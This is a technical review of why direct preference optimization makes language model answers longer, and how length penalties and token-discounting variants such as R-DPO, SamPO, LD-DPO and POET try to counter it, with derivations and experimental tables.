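∂L/∂π(y_w|x) · ∇π(y_w|x) = −β · σ(−margin) · ∇ log π(y_w|x)

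The same calculation for the rejected response gives the same coefficient with the opposite sign. The ratio in the proof is exactly 1 when measured in log-probabilities, regardless of the lengths of the responses.

The DPO gradient gives the chosen and rejected responses equal weight, even when their probabilities are very different. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a 200-token rejected response is e^100, or about 10^43, times as probable as a 300-token chosen one. If this ratio determined the relative strength of the two updates, the rejected response would have practically no influence. Raheja and Pochhi print a related inequality that makes the loss more sensitive to the rejected response. They state it in terms of log-probabilities, and in that form it conflicts with the DPO gradient they give in the same paper.

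In Liu and colleagues' measurements of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the gap in log-probability between the two responses closely follows the difference in their lengths. This supports the paper's assumption that longer responses have lower probabilities. Liu and colleagues also read the gap as reflecting the implicit reward, but the gap leaves out the reference model. Before the first training step, it can be −100 for a pair whose implicit reward margin is 0.

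The EOS decomposition gives a reason to think that lowering the probability of rejected responses also affects answer length, so the problem may not come mainly from longer chosen responses. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the way the loss counted rejected responses influenced length as much as the way it counted chosen ones. With ordinary DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 393 tokens. Applying their discount only to chosen responses reduced the average to 352, and applying it only to rejected responses reduced it to 351. On MT-Bench, discounting only the rejected responses shortened answers by 40 tokens, compared with 21 for discounting only the chosen ones.

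## Does the extra length come from the data or from the objective?

Researchers have offered three explanations for why answers grow, and they make different predictions.

The oldest explanation is that the extra length comes from the data. Annotators choose the longer answer slightly more often, so the policy learns to write longer answers. If this is right, answers should get shorter when the chosen responses are the shorter ones, and rebalancing the pairs should reduce the extra length. Any method that learns from the same labels, including RLHF, should also lengthen answers.

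Lu and colleagues argue that the DPO objective adds a length bias of its own because it sums log-ratios over tokens. If so, a loss that counts tokens differently should produce shorter answers from the same preference pairs. The strongest form of the claim also implies that DPO lengthens answers even when the chosen and rejected responses are equally long.

Park and colleagues suggest that the extra length comes from drift. As the policy changes, it starts to write answers unlike any in the dataset, and no labels exist to correct the implicit reward on those answers. If the reward rises with length there, the policy will keep getting longer. This explanation predicts that the reward should correlate with length on the policy's own answers but not on the dataset's. On-policy pairs should reduce the problem, because they supply labels for the kind of answers the policy writes.

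### Can a small gap in the data double the length?

In HH, chosen responses are only 3.9 tokens longer than rejected ones on average, yet a model's answers can double in length. Park and colleagues make a similar point about RLHF, where answers grow by far more than the length gap in the data. This growth could occur because the optimal policy, which is the same for RLHF and DPO, amplifies small preferences by an amount we can roughly calculate.

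Suppose each extra token adds a small amount c to the reward. Suppose also that both responses in a pair are independent samples from the reference model, whose response lengths have variance v. Under the Bradley-Terry model, chosen responses will then be about c·v tokens longer than rejected ones on average. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of an n-token response by a factor proportional to exp(cn/β). If lengths are roughly normally distributed, this raises the average length by c·v/β. Therefore

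increase in average length ≈ (average chosen length − average rejected length) / β

| Dataset | Gap in the data (tokens) | Increase at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 3.9 | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| TL;DR | 2.7 | 5 | 27 | 54 |

Responses average about 78 tokens in HH and 37 in TL;DR, so even these small gaps could double the length at β = 0.05. The formula also predicts longer answers at smaller β, which Park and colleagues observed.

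The formula does much worse on UltraFeedback. Given the 34-token gap that Huang and colleagues measured there, it predicts an increase of 340 tokens at β = 0.1, but Phi-2's answers grew by only 24. UltraFeedback's responses come from many different models, which breaks the assumption that both responses in a pair are samples from the reference model, and a single pass through the data may leave the policy far from the optimum. The formula is a poor forecast, but it shows that a 5% gap can be enough to double the length.

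Human labels in other datasets lean towards longer answers too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a language model labelled pairs by the principle that longer is better. Its labels matched 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another preference dataset. The paper also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in its data. An RLHF reward model gives each response a single score instead of a sum over tokens, so answers can grow longer without DPO's sum over tokens, though that sum could still make the growth worse.

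### Does the implicit reward favour length?

To test the drift explanation, Park and colleagues compared implicit reward with response length for models trained at β = 0.1, with and without a length penalty. They found little or no correlation on the dataset's chosen and rejected responses, except with a strong penalty, where the correlation was negative. On the policy's own answers, reward rose with length in every case. A linear regression on length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in reward, or a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68. The pattern was similar at other values of β.

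Lamparth and colleagues give a lower range for the same experiments, 19 to 37% in 11 of 12 penalized settings. The two ranges appear to cover different runs. Park and colleagues' range is for β = 0.1 and includes models without a penalty, while twelve penalized settings would be every combination of two datasets, three values of β and two penalty strengths. The ranges are therefore compatible, and in both, length explains less than half of the variance in reward.

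Park and colleagues conclude that drift causes length exploitation in DPO. They reason that a DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so this reward must cause any exploitation. But every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. If we put r = β log(π/π_ref) into the formula for the optimal policy, we get π back, whatever π is. This would be true even of a model that had learned to answer everything in one word, so the implicit reward describes how the policy has changed but does not explain why.

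The weak correlation on the dataset is also hard to interpret, because the regression apparently mixes responses to different prompts. DPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so a policy could favour the longer response within each pair while the overall correlation stayed near zero. Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy between overall and within-prompt correlations in five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, a published length correction reduced the average size of the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation within prompts rose to 0.116.

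### Why reward rises with length on a model's own answers

The correlation on the policy's own answers has a simpler possible cause. Given a prompt and the text so far, the expected log-ratio of the policy's next token is

Σ_a π(a | x, y_<t) · log[ π(a | x, y_<t) / π_ref(a | x, y_<t) ]

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. This is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is never negative. As the policy writes, each new token therefore adds zero or more to the running total on average. Longer answers tend to end with a higher total, even if training has taught the model nothing about length.

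Suppose that at every step there are two equally good words. The reference model picks each with probability 0.5, while the policy picks the first with probability 0.6. Training has not changed when the model stops. The log-ratio is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 for the first word and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223 for the other. On the policy's own text, the average is

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020 per token

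so the expected total is 2 after 100 tokens and 6 after 300. On text written by the reference model, the average is −0.020, and the total falls with length instead.

The same example shows how much variance length can explain. If the log-ratio of each token has mean m and variance s², and the tokens are independent of one another and of the length n, a regression of the total on length gives

R² = m² · Var(n) / ( m² · Var(n) + s² · E[n] )

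With an average length of 150 tokens and a standard deviation of 75, R² is 28%. If the policy picks the first word with probability 0.65 instead of 0.6, R² rises to 47%. This is close to the range that Park and colleagues report, although the model in the example has no preference for length. The match is partly luck, since real tokens are not independent and training changes some tokens much more than others. Still, an R² of this size is not evidence of exploitation on its own.

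The contrast with the dataset may not be evidence of it either. The policy did not generate the dataset's responses, so their log-ratios need not be positive on average. A reward could therefore track length on the policy's answers and not on the dataset simply because the policy generated only its own answers.

A real change in when the model stops would also produce the correlation. In the earlier example, the probability of stopping at the end of a sentence falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Each time the model continues past the end of a sentence, the log-ratio gains log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12, and when the model stops, the log-ratio loses 0.69. Counting only these decisions, the total is −0.22 for a five-sentence answer and 1.54 for a twenty-sentence answer, and this difference reflects a learned preference for length. If training had made the model stop sooner, the correlation would be negative,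 so the KL argument does not guarantee a positive correlation for every policy. Park and colleagues report only the total log-ratio, but researchers could separate the two causes by splitting it into a part for the decision to stop or continue and a part for the choice of words.

Their penalized models fit the KL argument well. These models wrote answers only slightly longer than the SFT model's, yet length still explained a substantial share of their reward. Lamparth and colleagues treat this correlation as part of a structural weakness in DPO, but any policy that has moved away from its reference model could show it. Park and colleagues' finding that KL divergence and length were only weakly correlated is compatible with the KL argument, because they compared different models, which can change by very different amounts per token. The KL argument concerns longer and shorter answers from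 the same model.

Reward also rises with length in a model that did not learn from preference pairs. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct final answers, to sample 32 solutions to a problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The reference model was Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The running total of the log-ratio rose with the number of tokens in all 32 solutions, and longer solutions tended to end with a higher total.

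Yang and colleagues call this a length bias and warn against using implicit reward to pick the best solution, because wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones. All the solutions they measured answer the same question, which avoids the problem of mixing prompts, but they tested only that question and one model. Reinforcement learning may also have taught the model to reason at greater length, in which case part of the rise would come from a change in when the model stops.

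Lamparth and colleagues also cite a result from a 2024 follow-up by Rafailov and others as support for drift. The experiment used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step and extends the most probable ones. With more than five candidates, a DPO model's TL;DR summaries became extremely long, although its parameters had not changed. A stronger search for high-scoring text can therefore produce very long answers. But the same thing happened with a model trained by PPO, so the effect is not specific to the DPO objective.

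### What happens when the chosen responses are shorter?

In 2024, Lu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the objective by changing the length gap in the data. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each set and on the full dataset, and repeated the training with SamPO, their modified DPO loss, which counts the same number of randomly sampled tokens from each response.

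The table gives the average score on five benchmarks and the score on one of them, IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions such as a required format. Before preference training, the model averaged 49.7 on the five benchmarks and scored 37.2 on IFEval.

| Training pairs | DPO, average | SamPO, average | DPO, IFEval | SamPO, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
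| Chosen always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 |

Switching from longer to shorter chosen responses lowered scores by more than ten points on average with DPO, but by only one point with SamPO. A length gap in the data can therefore do far more damage when the loss sums over every token, which supports the view that the objective matters. It also means the data and the objective interact, so we cannot simply assign part of the effect to each.

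The details fit less well with Lu and colleagues' claim that DPO overestimates rewards when chosen responses are longer and that this lowers performance. If so, SamPO should help most on the pairs with longer chosen responses, but it scored slightly below DPO there. DPO scored one point lower with those pairs than with the full dataset, but that could be because there were fewer than half as many pairs. Nearly all of SamPO's advantage was on the pairs with shorter chosen responses, where DPO had almost destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions.

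That collapse may have happened because the longer rejected responses gave DPO more tokens to push down than up, or because the model learned to write answers too short to meet the instructions. Benchmark scores cannot distinguish these possibilities. They also do not test the strongest claim about the objective, that DPO would lengthen answers even when every chosen response is shorter than the rejected one.

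Lu and colleagues also tracked the implicit reward margin on a shared test set. The margin followed a similar path for the model trained on longer chosen responses and the one trained on all pairs. It followed a different path for the model trained on shorter chosen responses, whose rewards they describe as completely underestimated. This is also what we would expect if the extra length came from the data. Chosen responses in UltraFeedback tend to be longer, so a model that has learned to prefer shorter ones will give many test pairs a low or negative margin.

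The two sets of pairs may also differ in more than length. When the shorter response wins, the longer one may contain a serious error or ignore the instructions, so a model could learn something different about quality from each set. This weakens comparisons between the two sets but does not affect the comparison between DPO and SamPO on the same pairs.

### Same pairs, different models

Meng and colleagues changed the starting model and the preference pairs together, but Lu and colleagues trained two models on the same UltraFeedback pairs. DPO lengthened Tulu2-13B-SFT's AlpacaEval 2 answers from 262 to 372 tokens (42%), while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's went from 421 to 422.

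Neither the data nor the objective alone can explain this difference, because both models trained on the same pairs with the same loss. Some training settings may have differed between the models. Lu and colleagues attribute Llama's stability to its earlier training, which included RLHF and DPO. That would fit the data explanation if the model had already learned most of the annotators' preference for length, but the stability could also have other causes.

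They also ran an iterative version of DPO, which updates the reference model during training and so lets the policy move further from its starting point. Tulu's answers got longer, averaging 400 tokens instead of 372, but Llama's got shorter, averaging 403 instead of 422. This suggests that moving further from the starting point doesn't always lengthen answers.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also allows a rough comparison between on-policy pairs and off-policy pairs, which are written by other models. Its answers stayed the same length after training on UltraFeedback's off-policy pairs, and became 2% shorter after training on on-policy pairs in Meng and colleagues' experiment. UltraFeedback's pairs also favour longer responses, unlike the on-policy set, so both the drift and data explanations predict more growth with UltraFeedback. The difference was small, and it may have another cause because the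 two teams used different training settings.

This model is a poor test case, however, because its answers barely change in either experiment. A better test would start from a model like Tulu2-13B-SFT, whose answers do get longer, and train it with on-policy and off-policy pairs that have the same length gap.

On-policy data may not be enough to prevent extra length. Reinforcement learning scores fresh answers from the current model throughout training, yet answers still get longer. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a language model scored answers against a checklist. Items that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of them. The answers of the model being trained grew longer, so new labels on a model's current answers can still reinforce length when the scoring favours it.

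## What does an explicit length penalty do?

If annotators or reward models favour longer responses, a developer can try to cancel the effect by penalising the policy for every token it writes. Park and colleagues added such a penalty to DPO in 2024, in a method called R-DPO. Its loss differs from the DPO loss by one term per preference pair, which depends only on the lengths of the two responses.

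### From the penalty to the loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts α for each token. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the problem becomes

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) − α|y| ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the original problem with r(x, y) − α|y| in place of r(x, y), so the solution has the same form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − α|y|) / β ) / Z(x)

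Solving for the reward moves the penalty to the other side of the equation, where its sign changes:

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + α|y| + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry again subtracts one reward from the other, Z(x) drops out, and the loss is

L_R-DPO = −E[ log σ( margin + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ) ]

where the margin is the same as in DPO.

The length term has a plus sign for the chosen response, even though it comes from a penalty, because r is the reward behind the annotators' choices, which were made without the penalty. If annotators like long answers, r includes that preference. The equation for r splits it into a part that the policy learns and a length part of α per token. When the annotator chose the longer response, length accounts for some of the choice, so the policy needs a smaller margin. When the annotator chose the shorter response, the policy needs a larger margin to outweigh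 the length term.

In the pair with a 300-token and a 200-token response, α = 0.01 gives a length term of 1. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference, so if annotators prefer the longer response 73% of the time, the length term fully accounts for this preference, and the policy keeps the two responses at the same odds as in the reference model. If annotators are evenly split, the policy learns to favour the shorter response by a margin of 1. α therefore sets how much extra reward a longer response needs to offset its length, which at 0.01 is one unit for every 100 extra tokens.

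### Plus or minus?

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a survey (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), puts a minus sign before the length term in the R-DPO loss, both in the text and in a table of DPO variants. Yet the objective just above the loss subtracts α|y|, as Park and colleagues' objective does.

With a positive α, a loss containing margin − α(|y_w| − |y_l|) rewards length. This loss implies that r equals β times the log-ratio, minus α|y|, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) + α|y|) / β ), which gives every token a bonus. Changing the minus sign in the loss to a plus sign penalizes length instead.

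Subtracting the length term is an easy mistake to make, because several other methods in the same table subtract something from the margin. SimPO, for instance, subtracts a constant γ to require a larger margin for the chosen response. Subtracting α(|y_w| − |y_l|) would likewise require a larger margin when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, and so push the chosen response's probability up harder.

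Anyone with an implementation can test the sign before training starts, when every margin is 0. For the 300/200 pair with α = 0.01, the loss should be 0.31 if the chosen response is longer and 1.31 if it is shorter, and the wrong sign swaps these values.

### How the penalty changes training

The lengths in a preference pair are fixed, so the length term contributes no gradient of its own. R-DPO raises and lowers the same tokens as DPO and changes only the weight of each pair, which becomes

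σ( −margin − α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

Park and colleagues compare this to a separate learning rate for each example. In the earlier calculation, where every token had a log-ratio of 0.01 and β was 0.1, the 300/200 pair had a weight of 0.475 when the longer response was chosen and 0.525 when the shorter one was. Setting α = 0.01 changes these weights to 0.25 and 0.75. The weight multiplied by the number of chosen tokens then falls from 143 to 75 when the longer response is chosen and rises from 105 to 150 when the shorter one is, so the pair with the shorter chosen response now has the larger product.

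R-DPO's weight on each pair is always positive, so a training step on a pair whose chosen response is longer than the rejected one still makes the chosen response more likely, but by less than in DPO. R-DPO shortens answers only by changing how much each pair counts relative to the others, and it treats two responses of equal length exactly as DPO does.

The size of the shift in balance depends on α and on the difference in length. The table gives the weight at the first training step for a pair whose chosen response is longer. If the chosen response is shorter, the weight is 1 minus the value shown. DPO gives 0.5 in every case.

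| Extra tokens in the chosen response | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.450 | 0.269 |
| 100 | 0.378 | 0.269 | 0.007 |
| 300 | 0.182 | 0.047 | less than 0.000001 |

In the bottom right corner, the penalty effectively deletes the pair from the data. With a large α and a dataset of long responses, the model therefore starts out training almost entirely on pairs in which the shorter response won.

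### How strong is a given α?

In the formula for the best policy, if two responses have the same reward r, each extra token multiplies the longer one's relative probability by exp(−α/β). With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 0.905 per token, or 0.37 for ten extra tokens and 0.000045 for a hundred. At β = 0.5, the factor for a hundred extra tokens is only 0.14. The same α therefore penalizes length much more at low β, where ordinary DPO also lengthens answers most.

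In the rough model used earlier to explain how a small length gap can double the length of answers, each token adds c to the reward. With the penalty, each token adds c − α, so setting α equal to c should remove the pull of length at every β. The value of c is about the length gap between chosen and rejected responses divided by the variance in length, which gives 0.0007 for HH and 0.015 for TL;DR. The penalty needed can therefore differ between datasets by a factor of twenty, mostly because HH responses vary much more in length than the Reddit summaries in TL;DR.

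In their main comparison of lengths, Park and colleagues used α = 0.01 for HH and 0.05 for TL;DR, about 14 and 3 times these estimates. If training had reached the optimum, the models should have written much shorter answers than the SFT model, but they wrote slightly longer ones. The estimates are rough because the HH lengths are heavily skewed and the responses are not samples from the SFT model, but these problems probably don't fully explain a factor of 14. More likely, training ended far from the optimum. The formula shows whether a given change in α should lengthen or shorten answers, but a developer still has to find the right value by trial.

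### Park and colleagues' results

Park and colleagues tested β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and on HH they tried α at 0.005 and 0.01 alongside ordinary DPO. For each setting, they sampled 256 answers and had GPT-4 compare each with the dataset's preferred answer.

The penalty shortened answers. Average length stayed close to the SFT model's, and the penalized models no longer wrote answers far longer than those in the dataset. At equal β, win rates rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Each win rate had a 90% interval of about ±5 points, so two models would have to differ by roughly 7 points for the difference to be significant. The test could therefore have missed a modest gain or loss.

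Park and colleagues argue that, since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, a model that keeps its win rate while writing much less may have improved in other ways. This is reasonable, but they had no length-adjusted win rate to measure the improvement.

The headline gains come from a different comparison. Penalized models with a low β wrote answers about as long as the ordinary DPO model's at β = 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR, apparently in percentage points. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 20% "when controlling for length", which means that the models compared had similar average lengths, not that the win rates were statistically adjusted.

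The models in this comparison differ in both α and β, and a high β also holds back useful changes. For a developer who needs answers of a certain length, lowering β and adding a penalty works much better than raising β. But in the runs with equal β, adding a penalty changed the win rate by close to zero, so the 20-point gain should not be expected from adding a penalty to an existing DPO set-up.

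Some settings are uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. It gives β = 0.01 for one group of the matched runs, but that value isn't in its list of tested values and is probably a typo for 0.1. For TL;DR, it gives α as 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and as 0.02 and 0.05 in another. The smaller values are more plausible, because at α = 0.5 a chosen summary only 20 tokens longer than the rejected one would start with a weight of 0.00005. The paper also names two versions of GPT-4 as the judge, which could matter if they are biased toward length to different degrees.

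The penalty looks better at equal β in the two-epoch training run on HH that Park and colleagues followed. At the end, the penalized model had a higher win rate than the ordinary one, wrote answers almost half as long, and had less than 40% of the ordinary model's KL divergence. Much of the drop in KL divergence comes from the shorter answers. The divergence is a sum over tokens, so halving the length would roughly halve it even if the policy had changed just as much at each token. Per token, the penalized model's divergence was perhaps 20% lower.

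On Phi-2, trained on UltraFeedback with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the penalty had very little effect. Average answer length on MT-Bench fell from 276 to 269, and the score rose from 6.48 to 6.50. All the shortening came from the second turn of each conversation, where the score fell from 5.81 to 5.71. In the first turn, answers became slightly longer and the score rose from 7.14 to 7.29. With 80 questions, differences this small may be noise.

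By the arithmetic above, α = 0.05 should be a severe penalty on UltraFeedback, where responses run to hundreds of tokens. A pair whose lengths differ by 100 tokens starts with a weight of either 0.007 or 0.993. Yet the answers became only 3% shorter, which is further evidence that the size of α is a poor predictor of how much shorter the answers will be.

### What happens over several rounds of DPO?

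All of these experiments trained once on a fixed set of pairs. In iterative DPO, the model writes new pairs after each round of training and learns from those in the next. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, found that length becomes a bigger problem in this setting and added Park and colleagues' penalty to control it. (This team is not the one behind LD-DPO.)

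They began with openchat-3.5-0106, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. A round normally has these steps:

1. The latest model writes two responses to each prompt.
2. Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model, scores them, and the higher-scoring response becomes the chosen one.
3. The latest model trains on these pairs with the R-DPO loss, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model.
4. The trained model starts the next round.

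The first round was different. It took its pairs from Nectar, an existing dataset with responses ranked by GPT-4, and used no penalty.

Each round sets a new reference model, so the KL term never pulls the policy back to where it started. A preference for length in the reward model can therefore add up from round to round. The penalty also adds up, because in the ideal solution each penalized round multiplies a response's relative probability by another exp(−α/β) for each token.

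Three rounds without the penalty produced answers averaging about 5,600 characters (the unit is again inferred) on AlpacaEval 2, almost three times the length of GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues say these answers contain meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. The pairs in the second and third rounds were on-policy, so this is further evidence that on-policy data alone does not prevent length exploitation.

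With the penalty, length hardly changed after the first round:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| After round 1 (no penalty) | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| After round 2 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| After round 3 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Iterative DPO without a penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

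The penalty lowered the raw win rate by 7 points and raised the length-controlled one by 5. (The paper's text puts the length-controlled win rate of the unpenalized model at 12%, which conflicts with the 45.5% in its table. The gap between that model's two win rates is 12 points, so this is probably what the text means.)

The penalized model also had higher scores on two other benchmarks, with no adjustment for length. It scored 7.02 on MT-Bench, against 6.41 for the unpenalized iterative model, and won 20.7% on Arena-Hard, against 18.1%. This is stronger evidence than Park and colleagues had that a penalty can improve answers, although the unpenalized model had become so wordy that it was not hard to beat. Ordinary DPO with one round of training won 22.1% on Arena-Hard, more than either iterative model.

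Liu and colleagues set α to 0.02 in the second and third rounds and report no other values. They tuned β in each round of the unpenalized run, choosing from 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and reused those values with the penalty. They left out the penalty in the first round because most top models on AlpacaEval 2 write answers of around 2,000 characters, while their starting model wrote 1,376. They let the answers grow to about that length, then used the penalty to keep them there. The final average of 2,045 nearly matches the benchmark baseline's 2,049, which is why the raw and length-controlled win rates are almost the same. A developer with other users would have no reason to aim for that length.

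The model also got worse at maths. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round, then fell to 66.4% and 65.8% in the two penalized rounds. The penalty may have discouraged the model from writing out its steps. But the second round also introduced on-policy pairs and a new source of labels, and there are no GSM8K scores for the unpenalized iterative model, so we can't tell which change caused the drop.

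### A later test of length-regularized DPO

The developers of Ling, a family of language models with up to about 300 billion parameters, tried a length-regularized form of DPO early in development and found that ordinary DPO did better, particularly on maths and coding (*Every FLOP Counts*, 2025). They concluded that the length penalty controls verbosity but risks penalizing the longer answers that complex tasks need.

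This could happen because of how the penalty changes the weights. Suppose a factual question has answers of 30 and 20 tokens, a programming task has answers of 900 and 600 tokens, and the longer answer is better in both. With α = 0.01, the factual pair starts with a weight of 0.475, slightly less than in DPO. The programming pair starts with 0.047, so the model learns little from it. If the 600-token program were the better one, the pair would start with a weight of 0.953. In both tasks, the longer answer is 1.5 times as long as the shorter one, but a per-token penalty has the most influence on tasks that need long answers.

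### One price for every prompt

A fixed α penalizes every token equally, whatever the prompt asks for. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why this is a problem for a model that reasons briefly before producing a search query. The reasoning may be short because the user's intention is obvious, or because the model has ignored the input and guessed a popular query. Long reasoning may be repetitive, or it may contain an inference the answer depends on. A penalty on length alone cannot distinguish these cases. When the developers kept a fixed penalty on during training, the model eventually dropped its reasoning faster than it could learn to produce relevant queries without it.

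They also advise against rewarding the model for reaching a set length, because it can get there by repeating itself. They want a one-sided rule under which reasoning should be no longer than the request requires, and extra brevity earns nothing unless the query stays good.

Most recent work on adjusting the penalty concerns reinforcement learning for reasoning models, where the training program can check whether an answer is correct. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises the penalty coefficient while the model's accuracy stays above a reference level, usually its accuracy before any shortening, and lowers the coefficient when accuracy drops below that level. All prompts still share one coefficient, but the developer no longer has to guess a fixed value.

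Other methods vary the penalty by prompt. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one from 2025 called the Adaptive Length Penalty. If the model writes G answers to prompt x and acc(x) is the share that are correct, the reward for an answer is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − k · |y| · max( acc(x), 1/G )

where k sets the overall strength. With eight answers per prompt, a token costs k when all eight are correct and k/8 when only one is. The cost stays at k/8 when none is correct, so the model never gets unlimited length for free. The method uses the model's own success rate as a measure of how much reasoning a prompt needs.

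*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also weakens the penalty on problems the model rarely solves, and applies it only to answers near the maximum length. Shorter answers receive no penalty, which is close to the one-sided rule. An answer that reaches the limit unfinished always gets the full penalty, so the model cannot gain by running to the limit on hard problems.

Developers still have to set the overall strength of the penalty in all of these methods. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested a range of values for its own coefficient, also called α but on a different scale from R-DPO's. At 1.0, answers became much shorter and the model improved little on its starting point. As α fell, answers grew steadily longer, while performance first improved and then levelled off. The chosen value, 0.33, is near the point where performance stops improving, so lowering it further would only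 make answers longer. Developers using R-DPO could choose α in the same way.

R-DPO could also use a different α for each prompt. The derivation still holds with α(x) in place of α, because both responses in a pair share the prompt. Choosing the values is harder, since a preference pair includes only which response won, with no success rate for judging how long a response the prompt needs. Dividing each response's score by its token count avoids that choice and in effect applies a penalty that varies by prompt.

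## What happens if the longer response's extra tokens are discounted?

R-DPO leaves the sum over tokens unchanged and adjusts only how much each pair counts. Three other methods change the sum so that the longer response's extra tokens add less to its score, or nothing. SamPO (Lu and colleagues, 2024) counts only a random subset of the longer response's tokens. LD-DPO (Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives less weight to the tokens beyond the shorter response's length. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces POET (Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training), which cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one.

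### How each method changes the sum

Let k be the number of tokens in the shorter response. SamPO then works as follows:

1. Compute the log-ratio of every token in both responses, each in its full context.
2. Draw k of the longer response's log-ratios at random, and keep all k of the shorter one's.
3. Add up each set, multiply by β, and put the difference into the DPO loss.

margin = β · Σ_{t in S_w} log-ratio(w_t) − β · Σ_{t in S_l} log-ratio(l_t)

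Here S_w and S_l are the two sets of k tokens. Lu and colleagues call each sum a down-sampled KL divergence, although the responses come from the dataset, not the policy.

Averaged over many draws, the sum for a response is k times its mean log-ratio, so the expected margin is β · k · (m_w − m_l). The part of the DPO margin that depends on the difference in length disappears. The other part remains, scaled by the shorter length instead of the average length.

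LD-DPO keeps the first k tokens of each response at full strength and raises the probability of every later token to a power λ between 0 and 1. (The paper writes α, which has nothing to do with R-DPO's α.) In logarithms, the power becomes a weight:

log π̂(y|x) = Σ_{t≤k} log π(y_t | x, y_<t) + λ · Σ_{t>k} log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with λ = 0 the tokens after the first k have no effect.

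POET cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one and trains on the resulting pair, without changing the loss. It has no hyperparameters to tune and works with losses other than DPO's, including SimPO's.

### The 300-token and 200-token pair

The table uses the earlier pair, with the longer response chosen, a log-ratio of 0.01 per token and β = 0.1.

| Method | Tokens counted in the longer response | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin |
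|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | all 300 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SamPO | 200 at random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| LD-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 200, plus 100 at half weight | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| POET | the first 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Real log-ratios vary from token to token, so SamPO's margin depends on which tokens it samples. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example with two equally good words, the margin for this pair has a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is more than the 0.10 that SamPO removes. However, the noise is unbiased and should largely average out over thousands of pairs.

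Two experiments suggest that the randomness in SamPO's sampling has little effect on results. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an iterative form of SamPO under three random seeds and got length-controlled win rates of 34.0%, 34.4% and 35.1%. Xiao and colleagues added SamPO's sampling to SimPO, which already scores a response by its average token log-probability. A random sample of tokens has the same average in expectation, so the sampling should add only noise. The length-controlled win rate fell from 20.0% to 19.6%, and answer length hardly changed.

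### Does LD-DPO contain a hidden length penalty?

The LD-DPO row in the table assumes that the reference model's later tokens are discounted in the same way as the policy's. But Liu and colleagues' derivation defines the discount only for the policy. Without the discount on the reference model, the method behaves quite differently.

Suppose both models give each token a log-probability of −1 before training. With λ = 0.5, the policy's discounted total for the 300-token response is −250, while the reference model's total is −300. The log-ratio is 50 and the implicit reward is 5, although the policy has not changed. The pair therefore starts with a weight of 0.007 if the longer response is chosen and 0.993 if the shorter one is. R-DPO gives the same weights with α = 0.05.

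The effect on real data would be milder, because later tokens are easier to predict. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues found that ignoring the extra tokens shifted the gap in log-probability by about 18 on average when the chosen response was longer, and by about 14 when the rejected one was. At λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, these shifts would give weights of about 0.29 and 0.66, compared with 0.5 in DPO. LD-DPO would then both discount the extra tokens and penalize length.

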